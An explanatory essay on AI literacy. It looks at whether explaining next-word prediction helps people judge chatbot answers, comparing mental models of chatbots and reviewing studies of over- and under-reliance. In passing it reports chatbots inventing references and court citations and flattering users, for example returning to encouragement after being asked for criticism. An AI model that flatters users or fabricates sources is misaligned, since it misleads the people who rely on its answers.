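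Even the original goal of predicting text is a poor guide to the abilities a model develops by pursuing it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes a hypothetical case history in which a bat farmer arrives with a cough and then "spikes a fever". A crude model can guess "fever" because coughs and fevers often appear together, but guessing well across thousands of unfamiliar cases requires something like a theory of the disease. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander makes the point with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though nobody doing a sum is thinking about either. He also describes Anthropic's research into how Claude predicts line breaks, which is purely a next-token task. The researchers found that the model tracks its place in the line as a position on a spiral in six dimensions,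 and compares positions by rotating the spiral. Nobody designed this method or could have deduced it from the training goal.

This also answers *A.I. Isn't People*, which claims that humanity understands language models "perfectly well" because the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a working one in 200 lines of code. Those lines contain the training procedure and the output loop. A large model stores what it has learned in billions of trained numbers, and researchers needed a separate investigation to explain even how a model produces a line break.

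*Mental Models Matter*, an essay by an engineering teacher, gives the best defence of teaching the mechanism. The teacher's students build a processor from logic gates and learn that a single core carries out one instruction at a time, even when it seems to be doing many things at once. The essay calls for the same understanding of language models, and concludes that a program computing probable next words is "fundamentally untrustworthy". Running one instruction at a time is a real limit on the core, but knowing about it doesn't show students whether a chess program running on that core plays well. Whether a chatbot is reliable is much more like the question about the chess program.

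None of this settles whether a chatbot understands anything. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* contrasts two views. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks that good prediction requires a model of the world, while Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. A user doesn't need to resolve this disagreement to decide whether to trust a reference.

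### What three explanations lead a user to expect

It is more useful to compare the expectations that different explanations create. The table compares the popular form of the next-word account, "autocomplete", with two alternatives. One is a shortened version of Piper's description, that a chatbot finds the response "that will get the highest approval from their creators". The other describes the chatbot as a very capable but fallible assistant, which is close to her advice to expect what a smart and motivated human would do. The table lists what a sensible listener might expect from each explanation and judges how well those expectations fit models of late 2026.

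| | "Autocomplete" | "Trained to give answers people approve of" | "A very capable but fallible assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Constant, since a plausible reference will do. Right about the kind of error, far too high on the rate | Some, wherever a fake would please. Right, but vague | Almost none, since a good assistant wouldn't make up a source. Too trusting |
| Flattery | Echoes the user, with no special bias towards praise. Misses it | Common. Right | Rare. Wrong |
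| Arithmetic | Poor, except for familiar sums. Wrong | Good where someone checks the answers. Right | Good, with slips. Right |
| Long software tasks | Falls apart after a few lines. Wrong | Passes the checks, perhaps without doing what the user needs. A useful warning | Often succeeds, needs review. Right |

"Autocomplete" was once an excellent guide to how models handled citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a study in which Walters and Wilder had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. According to *The Future of Everything Is Lies*, the description works well here because every input produces some output, so models tend to complete a task even when they shouldn't.

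The problem persists in newer systems that search the web, but at lower rates. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten such systems cited and found that between 3% and 13% had probably never existed. They then gave three models a tool for checking links. The share of dead links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, but GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. All of these models write token by token, so a user who knows only that cannot tell which ones are more likely to cite dead links.

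Courts have seen a similar improvement. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who logs legal cases involving material that AI made up, had counted 2,334 by late November 2026. But the quarterly number fell during the year from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Lawyers may also have learned to check AI's work, though they have not stopped using it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Someone who has learned to look only for fake cases won't catch arguments that subtly hurt the client, which Hicks also warns about.

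The approval account is most useful for explaining flattery. Novatorine, in *Explaining LLMs to laypeople*, attributes flattery to human feedback rather than to anything inherent in language models. *The Dangers of GenAI and AI illiteracy* quotes the journalist Ryan Broderick, who tried ChatGPT as a therapist in early 2025. When he pressed it for criticism, it gave some briefly and then went back to encouraging him. Developers still train models on human preferences, so people still have reason to expect flattery, as the approval account implies. The assistant account doesn't prepare them for it, since most people expect a capable colleague to say when a plan is bad.

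Arithmetic shows how an explanation of how models work can become outdated. Novatorine's explanation is long and mostly careful, and even describes training on mathematics with automatic checks, yet it concludes that users can't rely on models "to write math". There was some evidence for this. The Yale Review describes tests in which Apple's researchers added irrelevant details to school problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. All the models in the 2025 tests did substantially worse on such variations. Those models are old now, and a current chatbot can also use ordinary software for calculations.

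Proofs of open problems are a harder test, because no solution existed for a model to copy. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Someone who believed the model was "just autocomplete" would not have expected any of this. The model did produce the proofs one token at a time, as a defender of the phrase could reply, but if that is all the phrase means, it is compatible with any ability and doesn't help people predict what a model can do. The assistant account fits both the successes and the failures better. The model had tried about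 4,000 problems, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error.

Long software tasks also show that language models can do more than "autocomplete" suggests. While Piper worked on her column, Claude was modifying a video game for her. It had added three dozen minor characters, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error, worked out the cause and fixed it. *November Inflection* (2026) is by a programmer who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades, and has left it to AI since. The reader who disputed Piper's account had Claude add a feature to his project, but it contained several bugs, and some took so long to find that he judged the exercise break-even at best. Bugs like these are a good reason to review Claude's work, but they don't mean people should expect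 only autocomplete from it.

Describing a language model as an assistant also misleads people, because they apply what they know of human assistants. Among humans, one skill usually predicts similar skills, as The Yale Review points out. A lawyer who writes a polished brief has almost certainly not made up the cases in it, but a chatbot can write an equally polished brief and cite an invented case in the same tone as the real ones.

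### When a simple account protects

Calling a chatbot "autocomplete" protects a person who would otherwise trust it like an encyclopaedia, on a task where it often makes things up. Whether general distrust helps depends heavily on the error rate, e, because the fall in over-reliance must be more than (1 − e)/e times the rise in under-reliance. For references from GPT-3.5, e was 0.55 and this factor was 0.8, so blanket suspicion did little harm. For GPT-4's references, the factor was 4.6. If a chatbot invents one reference in twenty, the factor is 19, and general distrust will usually do more harm than good when all mistakes count equally. Experiments on teaching have measured rises in under-reliance. Advice to look up each reference before relying on it works much better as errors become rarer, because a person who checks can still use the nineteen good references.

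The same account makes people complacent when they take it to mean that language models can't do much. Piper notes that Harper kept promoting his essay as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. A reader who accepted that rebuttal would have less reason to prepare for changes at work, and perhaps less reason to limit what a coding agent may do to a company's database.

A slightly longer explanation avoids most of these problems: a chatbot writes its answer piece by piece, and its makers first trained it to continue human writing, then rewarded it for answers that people liked or that a program could check. A user who knows this can work out that the chatbot will probably be strong at mathematics and at code with good tests, that its opinion of her business plan is suspect, and that a reference it gives is safer to trust once something other than the model has confirmed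 it. She would still be unprepared for the slanted hotel assistant, because its bias did not come from training.

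## Do people who know more about AI trust it and use it less?

The second premise of the argument for teaching is that false beliefs about chatbots cause people to over-trust and misuse them. If so, people who already understand AI should use it differently from people who don't. People who do well on tests of AI knowledge are, on the whole, less keen to have AI do things that seem to need human qualities. In one experiment, people with higher AI literacy were also less likely to follow bad advice from a model, but they rejected some good advice too. People who merely rate their own knowledge highly show a different pattern.

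### Knowledge and willingness to use AI

Seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), by Tully, Longoni and Appel, mostly found that people who know more about AI want to use it less. The researchers also asked four groups what they expected, and between 64% and 74% of each predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at well-informed customers.

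One study of 27 countries measured knowledge with an index of AI talent, which counts AI job titles, programming activity and coursework. It measured receptivity, or willingness to use AI, with a 2021 poll that asked, for example, whether AI products make life easier. Doubling a country's talent score was associated with about 6 percentage points less agreement. Adjusting for life expectancy, education and income with the UN's Human Development Index reduced the gap to under 4 points. The talent index mostly reflects how many specialists a country has, so it is a poor measure of what an ordinary person there knows, and the poll was taken before ChatGPT was released.

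The other six studies tested individuals. Three used a 25-question test the researchers developed. The rest used 17 questions written by Claude and ChatGPT, one for each competency on Long and Magerko's list. The correlations in the table are calculated from the statistics Tully and colleagues report.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra right answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
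| 234 undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Used five kinds of AI product in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| 1,006 American adults | Prefer AI to a human for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General attitudes to AI products (1–7) | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Prefer AI to a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | −0.19 |
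| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Prefer AI to a human for ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks | |

The link between knowing more about AI and trusting or using it less is moderate at best. In the representative sample of American adults, people one standard deviation above the average test score placed themselves about 0.9 points further towards the human end of the scale than people one standard deviation below it. The same comparison gives a difference of only 0.2 points for general attitudes. Only one study looked at people's past use of AI, and it covered image generators, website designers and meditation apps as well as chatbots.

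The undergraduates' answers come closest to measuring misuse. The students read a page ChatGPT wrote about a war, then said how they would use such a tool for an opinion piece, a history report, a love poem and a short story. The scale ran from not using it at all to handing in its work unchanged. Students with lower test scores chose answers closer to handing in the work unchanged.

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to people seeing AI as magical. Someone who doesn't see how a program could pick out funny jokes without a sense of humour may be awed by it and want to use it. Participants with lower test scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Among the American adults, however, seeing AI as magical accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10-point change per right answer, or 10% to 30%. In the study of general attitudes, seeing AI as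 magical and feeling awe together accounted for roughly the whole link, but that link was tiny.

In the study of general attitudes, people with low scores rated AI less capable than other participants did and feared it more, so a higher opinion of its abilities doesn't explain why they wanted it. This counts against the second premise, that ignorance makes people overrate AI, but doesn't refute it, because the questions were about whether AI can do things like compose a song or pilot a plane. A person could doubt that AI can fly a plane and still believe every date a chatbot gives.

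The last study varied the kind of task. Half the participants judged tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The other half judged tasks from the same fields, such as checking a news outlet's facts and sources, that don't seem to need those qualities. People who knew more about AI were again less willing to use it for the first kind of task, but they were more willing to use it for the second.

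Careless answers could produce part of this pattern. People who click through a survey without reading it do badly on the test and tend to answer near the middle of every scale, so they seem more willing than others to use AI for tasks where most people are reluctant, and less willing where most people are keen. At the average test score of 10 out of 17, willingness to use AI was 1.17 points lower for the "human" tasks than for the others. Based on the reported slopes, this gap would shrink to about zero for people with 4 right answers, roughly the score expected from guessing among four options. However, Tully and colleagues screened out people who failed simple attention checks in this study. Among the undergraduates, 42% failed such a check, but the result remained significant without them.

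### Following good and bad advice

None of these seven studies recorded whether the AI's work was any good, so they can't show whether the people who wanted less of it had better judgment. Someone who refuses all help from a chatbot avoids its wrong answers but also misses its right ones. Being more willing to use AI isn't a mistake in itself either. For example, whether it is wise to let AI check a newspaper's sources depends on how well the AI does it.

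*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment to study how programmers with different levels of AI literacy responded to good and bad code suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering* accepted the design in January 2025, according to its list of *Registered Reports*, which are studies that reviewers judge before any data are collected.

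The protocol of *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* sets out three short Python programming tasks. In each, participants write their own code, see Copilot's version and may then revise theirs. Automatic tests show them how well both versions work. For one group, Copilot's code is good every time, but for the other it fails in the second task because it refers to columns that don't exist in the data. Copilot guessed the column names because it couldn't see the data file. Participants could see the file, so they had a way to catch the mistake.

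The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = change from first answer to final answer ÷ difference between first answer and advice

A person who first estimates 40, hears 50 from an adviser and settles on 42 has moved 2 of the 10 points toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.2. For code, the researchers replaced these distances with measures of how similar two pieces of code are in their characters, words and meaning. They also planned to account for participants' programming skill and general trust in AI, since a good programmer might both know more about AI and need less help.

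Leffrang reports in *Imperfections of Machine Learning* (2025) that, among the 542 participants, those with higher AI literacy took less advice, especially when it was bad. He calls this beneficial when the advice is bad but potentially harmful when it is good. Over-reliance fell, but under-reliance rose. Such mistrust could help people in the experiment, where half of the advice in the second task was bad, but hurt them at work with an assistant that is rarely wrong.

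General suspicion can also fail to help when an AI's advice is getting worse. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with help from an AI whose advice they made less reliable as the experiment went on. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

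### People who think they know a lot

Researchers at Aalto University in Finland found that ChatGPT users who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated their own performance more. In two experiments, about 500 people answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, some of them with ChatGPT's help. They then estimated how well they had done, and could earn extra money for an accurate estimate. According to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, ChatGPT improved people's performance, but its users generally thought they had done better than they had.

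Most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. They often pasted in the question and accepted the answer. People who work this way have little evidence about which of their answers are wrong. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI. That would fit someone who can explain tokens but never checks a result.

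However, the finding doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. General confidence could lead people both to rate their own AI literacy highly and to overestimate their test scores, even if knowing more about AI has no effect on how much they overestimate. This explanation is quite plausible because self-ratings of AI knowledge barely correlate with test results.

Hossain also relied on self-ratings, but looked at how students used AI rather than how well they thought they did. He sorted 382 undergraduates by the kind of AI use that best described their academic writing.

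| Type of reliance | What the student does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Uses AI for chosen purposes and checks what it produces | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | Uses it for limited jobs, such as outlining or rephrasing | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | Develops text over several rounds, with AI as a thinking partner | 30.4% |
| Dependent | Hands over writing and revises little | 4.5% |

For each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI literacy, a student's odds of being Dependent rather than Strategic were about one-ninth as high. Hossain concludes that literacy changes how students use AI rather than reducing their use. He says how much they rely on AI depends instead on how useful they find it and how well they expect to do with it.

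The evidence for this is weaker than the ratio suggests, because only 17 students were Dependent and the literacy questions overlap with the questions that define the types. A student who agrees with "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content" counts as more literate, and one who agrees that she verifies facts in AI text counts as more Strategic. We should expect the same students to agree with both. The questions also barely separate Instrumental from Dialogic use, although this matters less for the comparison between Strategic and Dependent students.

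Strategic students also reported using AI less. They averaged 2.3 out of 7 for using AI to plan an essay, compared with 4.6 for Instrumental students and 4.8 for Dependent students, and they also scored lowest at every other stage of writing. So the group that students with higher AI literacy tend to fall into seems to use AI less, as well as more carefully. Part of this difference comes from students who refuse AI on ethical grounds, because their questionnaire answers placed them in the Strategic group.

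### Why the findings conflict

Other research links knowledge of AI with more use. Hossain describes a 2025 study by Beckman and colleagues in which students with more digital and AI literacy were "enthusiastic" about generative AI and used it to support their learning, while those with less were uncertain about it and sometimes afraid. The protocol of *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* cites an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read about AI handed 14 percentage points more of their decisions to it, yet said they were less likely to use AI in future.

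The way researchers measure literacy explains some of the disagreement. Self-rating scales often count experience as knowledge. Seven of the 13 literacy questions in Hossain's survey cover prior exposure, such as "I have used generative AI for discipline-specific writing tasks". People who use AI a lot will score higher on such a scale whether or not they have learned anything about how it works. On a test with right answers, using AI more doesn't by itself raise a person's score. In the Searchlight poll discussed earlier, regular chatbot users did about as well as everyone else on the question of how a chatbot produces a reply.

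The last study by Tully and colleagues shows that the type of task matters as well. People who know more about AI may be less drawn to it in a survey about love poems but more drawn to it in one about data analysis. In Pinski's experiment, the AI generally improved people's results, so it was probably sensible for them to hand over more decisions, though they may also have had reasons to want less AI in their lives.

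However, people who rate their own knowledge of AI highly don't always rely on it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* cites a study in which clinicians who said they were unfamiliar with AI were seven times more likely to make treatment decisions in line with its recommendations.

The relation between knowledge and reliance also need not run in one direction. Leffrang describes an experiment in which 115 people used algorithmic advice in tasks such as estimating the market value of football players. People with low or high statistical literacy took more advice than those in the middle. If knowledge of AI works similarly, a little might make people wary, while more might show them when to trust a model. Knowledge would then lower reliance in a study of beginners and raise it in a study of specialists.

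### What a correlation cannot show

Even a consistent link between knowledge and caution wouldn't show that teaching makes people cautious. For example, a copywriter might read a great deal about language models because they threaten her job. She would score well on a test about them and prefer to have a human write an advertisement, but her job would explain both. A dentist whose job isn't threatened would not come to share her attitude by taking a course on tokens.

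Education could have a similar effect. People with more schooling may do better on a test of AI knowledge and also be more confident in their own writing, so they need a chatbot less. In Tully and colleagues' data, the link across countries shrank by 40% when the researchers controlled for human development, which suggests that such differences matter. The link among individuals remained when they controlled for general knowledge, interest in technology, desire for autonomy and gender. But the surveys of individuals mostly recorded age, gender and sometimes income or occupation, and the researchers do not list education among the details collected.

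Experience with AI changes both what people know about it and how much they trust it, which makes the link between the two harder to interpret. UC San Diego's *How can computer science educators teach students to calibrate their trust* describes a study of computing students that lasted a few weeks. Most students' trust in AI tools rose at first. Later they said they had realised that they needed to be competent programmers without the tools, which often produced incorrect code. Someone who tested these students at the end might conclude that knowing about AI had made them cautious, when both their knowledge and their caution came from encountering bugs.

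Tully and colleagues acknowledge that they measured literacy rather than changing it, and they call for research on how AI education affects receptivity. They also combined scores across many questions, so their studies don't show whether one particular false belief, such as that a model looks up answers in a database, accounts for the link between literacy and receptivity. Experiments that randomly choose whom to teach about AI can rule out differences in education, job and past experience as explanations.

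### Teaching as a way of discouraging use

If learning how AI works does make people want it less, teaching and discouragement are not fully separate proposals. The total harm from chatbots is

total harm = number of uses × average harm per use

Suppose a course leads people to use chatbots 20% less and reduces the average harm per use by 10%. Total harm falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of what it was. Most of the improvement comes from people using chatbots less, which a teacher's plea or a friend's disapproval might have achieved without any lesson. Such a course also shares the main drawback of discouraging use, because some of the lost uses would have been helpful. If Hossain is right that literacy changes how people use AI rather than how much, the first factor would stay at 1 and the whole benefit would come from better use. An evaluation of a course therefore has to record both how often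 people use chatbots afterwards and how many mistakes they make.

The two proposals might still discourage different uses of AI. The results of Tully and colleagues suggest that lessons would put people off AI mainly for tasks that seem to need human qualities, and might even encourage them to use it for calculation and data. That would please people who worry about students using AI to write stories or about chatbots as companions, but do little for those who worry about AI getting figures wrong.

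Tully and colleagues think public education about AI could unintentionally reduce people's interest in it. They suggest that companies selling to less knowledgeable customers might benefit from promoting "an aura of magic" around AI, though they add that this is not a call to exploit such customers. If this kind of marketing works, a company has a reason to leave its customers uninformed, and public education would work against its advertising.

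A person who loses interest in a chatbot after learning how it works has made the kind of informed choice that Moore and Ogbunu want people to be able to make. How informed that choice is depends on what the teacher includes. A course that teaches that chatbots invent references but leaves out how much newer models have improved is closer to a campaign against using chatbots.

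## Does teaching help people reject wrong answers?

Researchers can test a lesson by giving it to some people and not others, then showing everyone a mix of right and wrong answers from a chatbot. Few researchers have run this experiment with language models, and their results conflict. In the experiment that most closely fits the question, a short text led students to reject more right answers and didn't clearly help them reject wrong ones.

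### A four-minute text

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes earlier studies with more encouraging results. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that people over-relied less on an AI after reading a short warning that it performed worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel reported in 2023 that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and in 2024 Bo and colleagues found that reminders to verify an AI's information did the same. But much of the earlier research used simulated AI systems or university students, so Puppart and Aru tested high school seniors with real ChatGPT answers.

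Thirty-six Estonian students took part online in October 2024. All of them read a short introduction to ChatGPT that described its strengths. The 17 students in the control group read nothing else. The other 19 also read how ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, how to write a good prompt, and where it tends to fail, with screenshots of facts it invented and number problems it got wrong. Their text advised them to ask a question several times, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere. They spent 4.3 minutes reading on average, and the control group spent 0.9.

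The students then solved eight puzzles from a competition for seventh and eighth graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a solution by GPT-4o, and four of the eight solutions were wrong. Some of the errors were glaring. One puzzle was to find the heaviest of five objects that had been weighed in pairs on a faulty scale. GPT-4o calculated that one object weighed minus 200 grams but still reached a conclusion, which 19 of the 36 students accepted.

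| | Taught group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance, O) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance, U) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |

The difference in under-reliance is statistically significant (p = 0.025), meaning chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The difference in over-reliance is not significant, with Puppart and Aru reporting a p-value of 0.236. That value seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test, the kind they report for under-reliance, would give about 0.47.

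### The cost of general doubt

Half the answers in this experiment were wrong, so the rate of mistaken reliance for the control group is

M = 0.5 × 0.559 + 0.5 × 0.191 = 0.375

and for the taught group

M = 0.5 × 0.487 + 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.428

The students who had the lesson made more mistakes. The next table applies the same rates to models that are wrong more often or less often.

| Share of the model's answers that are wrong | M, control group | M, taught group |
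|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.5% | 46.3% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 22.8% | 38.0% |
| 2% | 19.9% | 37.1% |

As the formula implies, general doubt does more harm as models improve. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, a student who has had the lesson accepts 3.6 fewer wrong answers but rejects 8.9 more right ones. If only 10 are wrong, she accepts 0.7 fewer wrong answers and rejects 15.9 more right ones. On these figures, the lesson reduces mistakes only if the model is wrong more than about 71% of the time, and people would have little reason to use such a model.

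The lesson can be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. When half the answers are wrong, the damage must be at least 2.5 times as great. When one in ten is wrong, it must be at least 22 times as great. Some medical questions may meet that standard, but homework puzzles don't.

GPT-4o is also an old model. A current one would give students far fewer wrong answers on these puzzles, so the lower rows of the table better indicate what such a lesson would do now. Those figures depend on students accepting and rejecting answers at the same rates even when errors are rare, which nobody tested.

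### How much the Estonian result can bear

These calculations rest on data from 36 students. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval for the change in over-reliance that runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. For under-reliance, the interval runs from a rise of about 2 points to a rise of about 33. If both true changes were at the favourable ends of these ranges, the lesson would reduce mistakes whenever the model was wrong more than about 8% of the time. At the unfavourable ends, it would increase mistakes however often the model was wrong. Puppart and Aru suggest that even a larger study would probably not find a big effect on over-reliance, but their data are still consistent with one.

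The researchers also dropped five students who read the lesson in under 30 seconds. They had no such rule for the control group, whose text was much shorter. The taught group therefore lost its least careful readers, which probably made the lesson look better than it was.

The answer format may have made the lesson look worse than it was. Students first chose whether to use ChatGPT's recommendation. Those who declined then picked from four options that excluded ChatGPT's answer. When ChatGPT was right, they could not answer correctly even if they had solved the puzzle. For example, one question asks which of three rooms hides a lion. ChatGPT correctly chose the third room, but students who declined its recommendation were not given that option. In ordinary life, declining a right answer does much less harm when the person can find it unaided.

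Students who rejected a wrong answer usually didn't find the right one. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong recommendations and then chose the right answer 22 times, or 32%. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Even if a lesson made people better at spotting errors, they would still need another way to find the answer.

The lesson's practical advice was also of little use here, because the students saw a screenshot and couldn't rephrase the question or ask ChatGPT to explain a step. The experiment therefore tested whether the lesson changed how they judged a finished answer, and showed little about whether it would have changed how they used a live chatbot.

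Puppart and Aru suspect that students accepted wrong answers because they thought too fast. Students who spent longer deciding about wrong recommendations did accept fewer of them. But those who spent longer on right recommendations also rejected more of those, so students who took longer seem to have been more likely to reject any recommendation, not better at judging them. A student who has decided to solve a puzzle herself will take longer whether ChatGPT is right or wrong. The lesson made no clear difference to how long students took.

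### Teaching the mechanics alone

The Estonian text combined an explanation of how ChatGPT works with advice on using it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the explanation alone. Its video, which is under five minutes long and presents language models as machines, explains next-word prediction and training using the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the…". It gives no tips on prompting or checking answers.

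In August 2025, Chen's team assigned 604 American adults to watch this video, one of two others that presented language models differently, or no video. The participants then answered eight obscure factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right. Half of the answers, some right and some wrong, contradicted themselves. For example, one correctly stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving was completely banned there.

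Learning about next-word prediction made no difference to overall reliance. People who watched the machine video gave the same answer as Theta 75.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who watched no video. Viewers of the machine video did become more sensitive to contradictions. They agreed with 57.1% of self-contradictory answers, compared with an average of 62.3% across all four groups.

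That change isn't clearly an improvement, because half of the contradictory answers were right. Someone who rejected the answer about Port Royal ended up wrong. The habit may be more useful outside the experiment, where wrong answers probably contradict themselves more often than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot wrote explanations for 12 right and 12 wrong answers. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, all for wrong answers.

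Chen and colleagues had run an experiment with the same videos on 470 other people nine months earlier. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models, and more confident of getting them to do what they wanted, than those who watched no video. Tully's team had found that people who know more about AI tend to be less keen on it. In Chen's experiment, which assigned people at random, a short explanation had the opposite effect. But five minutes on next-word prediction makes a much smaller difference to people's knowledge than the differences in Tully's surveys, and a friendly narrated video may improve people's feelings whatever it explains.

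### Lessons with practice

A longer lesson had more promising results in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who didn't. The workshop covered how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. Pupils then discussed flawed answers and worked in small groups on tasks unrelated to the later test. They read a prompt, predicted whether it would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked another question if needed.

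Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, each with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out important information, but the pupils weren't told which.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
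| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils were also better at telling which of the chatbot's responses were adequate. Rewriting a good prompt didn't worsen their answers, but it lowered the scores of pupils without the workshop by about four points out of 20. This looks more like the selective caution that the argument for teaching depends on. The workshop reduced acceptance of poor prompts by 15 points and of good prompts by only 5, but the difference between these effects wasn't statistically significant, so the pupils may just have become warier of all the suggestions.

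The experiment can't show that knowing how models generate text helped. Everyone who learned this also spent part of the workshop practising the skills that Clerc's team later measured. Practice alone might have helped just as much. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed one group that received only the explanation and another that did only the practice.

The study also can't fully show that the workshop caused the differences. The researchers assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so a better science teacher could have raised either group's results. Their analysis accounts for similarities among each pupil's answers but not among classmates, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. In addition, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. If they were less diligent than the rest, their absence made the workshop look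 more effective than it was.

Accepting a poor prompt is also different from accepting a wrong answer. Clerc and colleagues say that neither their workshop nor their measurements covered checking facts against outside sources. The workshop may mainly help pupils get better answers in the first place. In the formula, such a lesson lowers e, the share of answers that are wrong, and may leave O and U unchanged.

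*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes another lesson that worked this way. Sixty people ranked items in survival exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after a lesson on prompting. People who ranked poorly alone got worse advice because the assistant tended to repeat their mistakes. In preliminary results, the lesson improved the advice by making the assistant less likely to copy wrong rankings, but didn't eliminate the problem.

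### When trained users still follow bad advice

Training people to use a model well might also make them trust it more. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment that tested this possibility with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short overview of prompt engineering, or how to write good instructions for a model. About half the consultants worked on a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The figures in a spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in interviews with company staff pointed to a different conclusion.

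| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Graders' rating of the recommendation's quality | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The overview seems to have made things worse, although the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The 11-point gap between the two groups with GPT-4 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, so chance could plausibly explain it. Still, consultants who had the overview finished sooner and wrote recommendations that were more convincing but more often wrong, which fits a plausible explanation. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that people with AI would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow its recommendation.

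On a set of tasks that GPT-4 handled well, the same overview was associated with slightly better work. The consultants may have learned to use GPT-4 more effectively without learning when to ignore it. This is evidence against courses that teach only prompting, but it provides little evidence about courses on how models work or fail.

Doctors with much more training also followed bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six invented patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,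 compared with 84.9% for those given suggestions without errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial does show that a serious risk remained after 20 hours of teaching, even among people who knew the subject well and were free to ignore ChatGPT.

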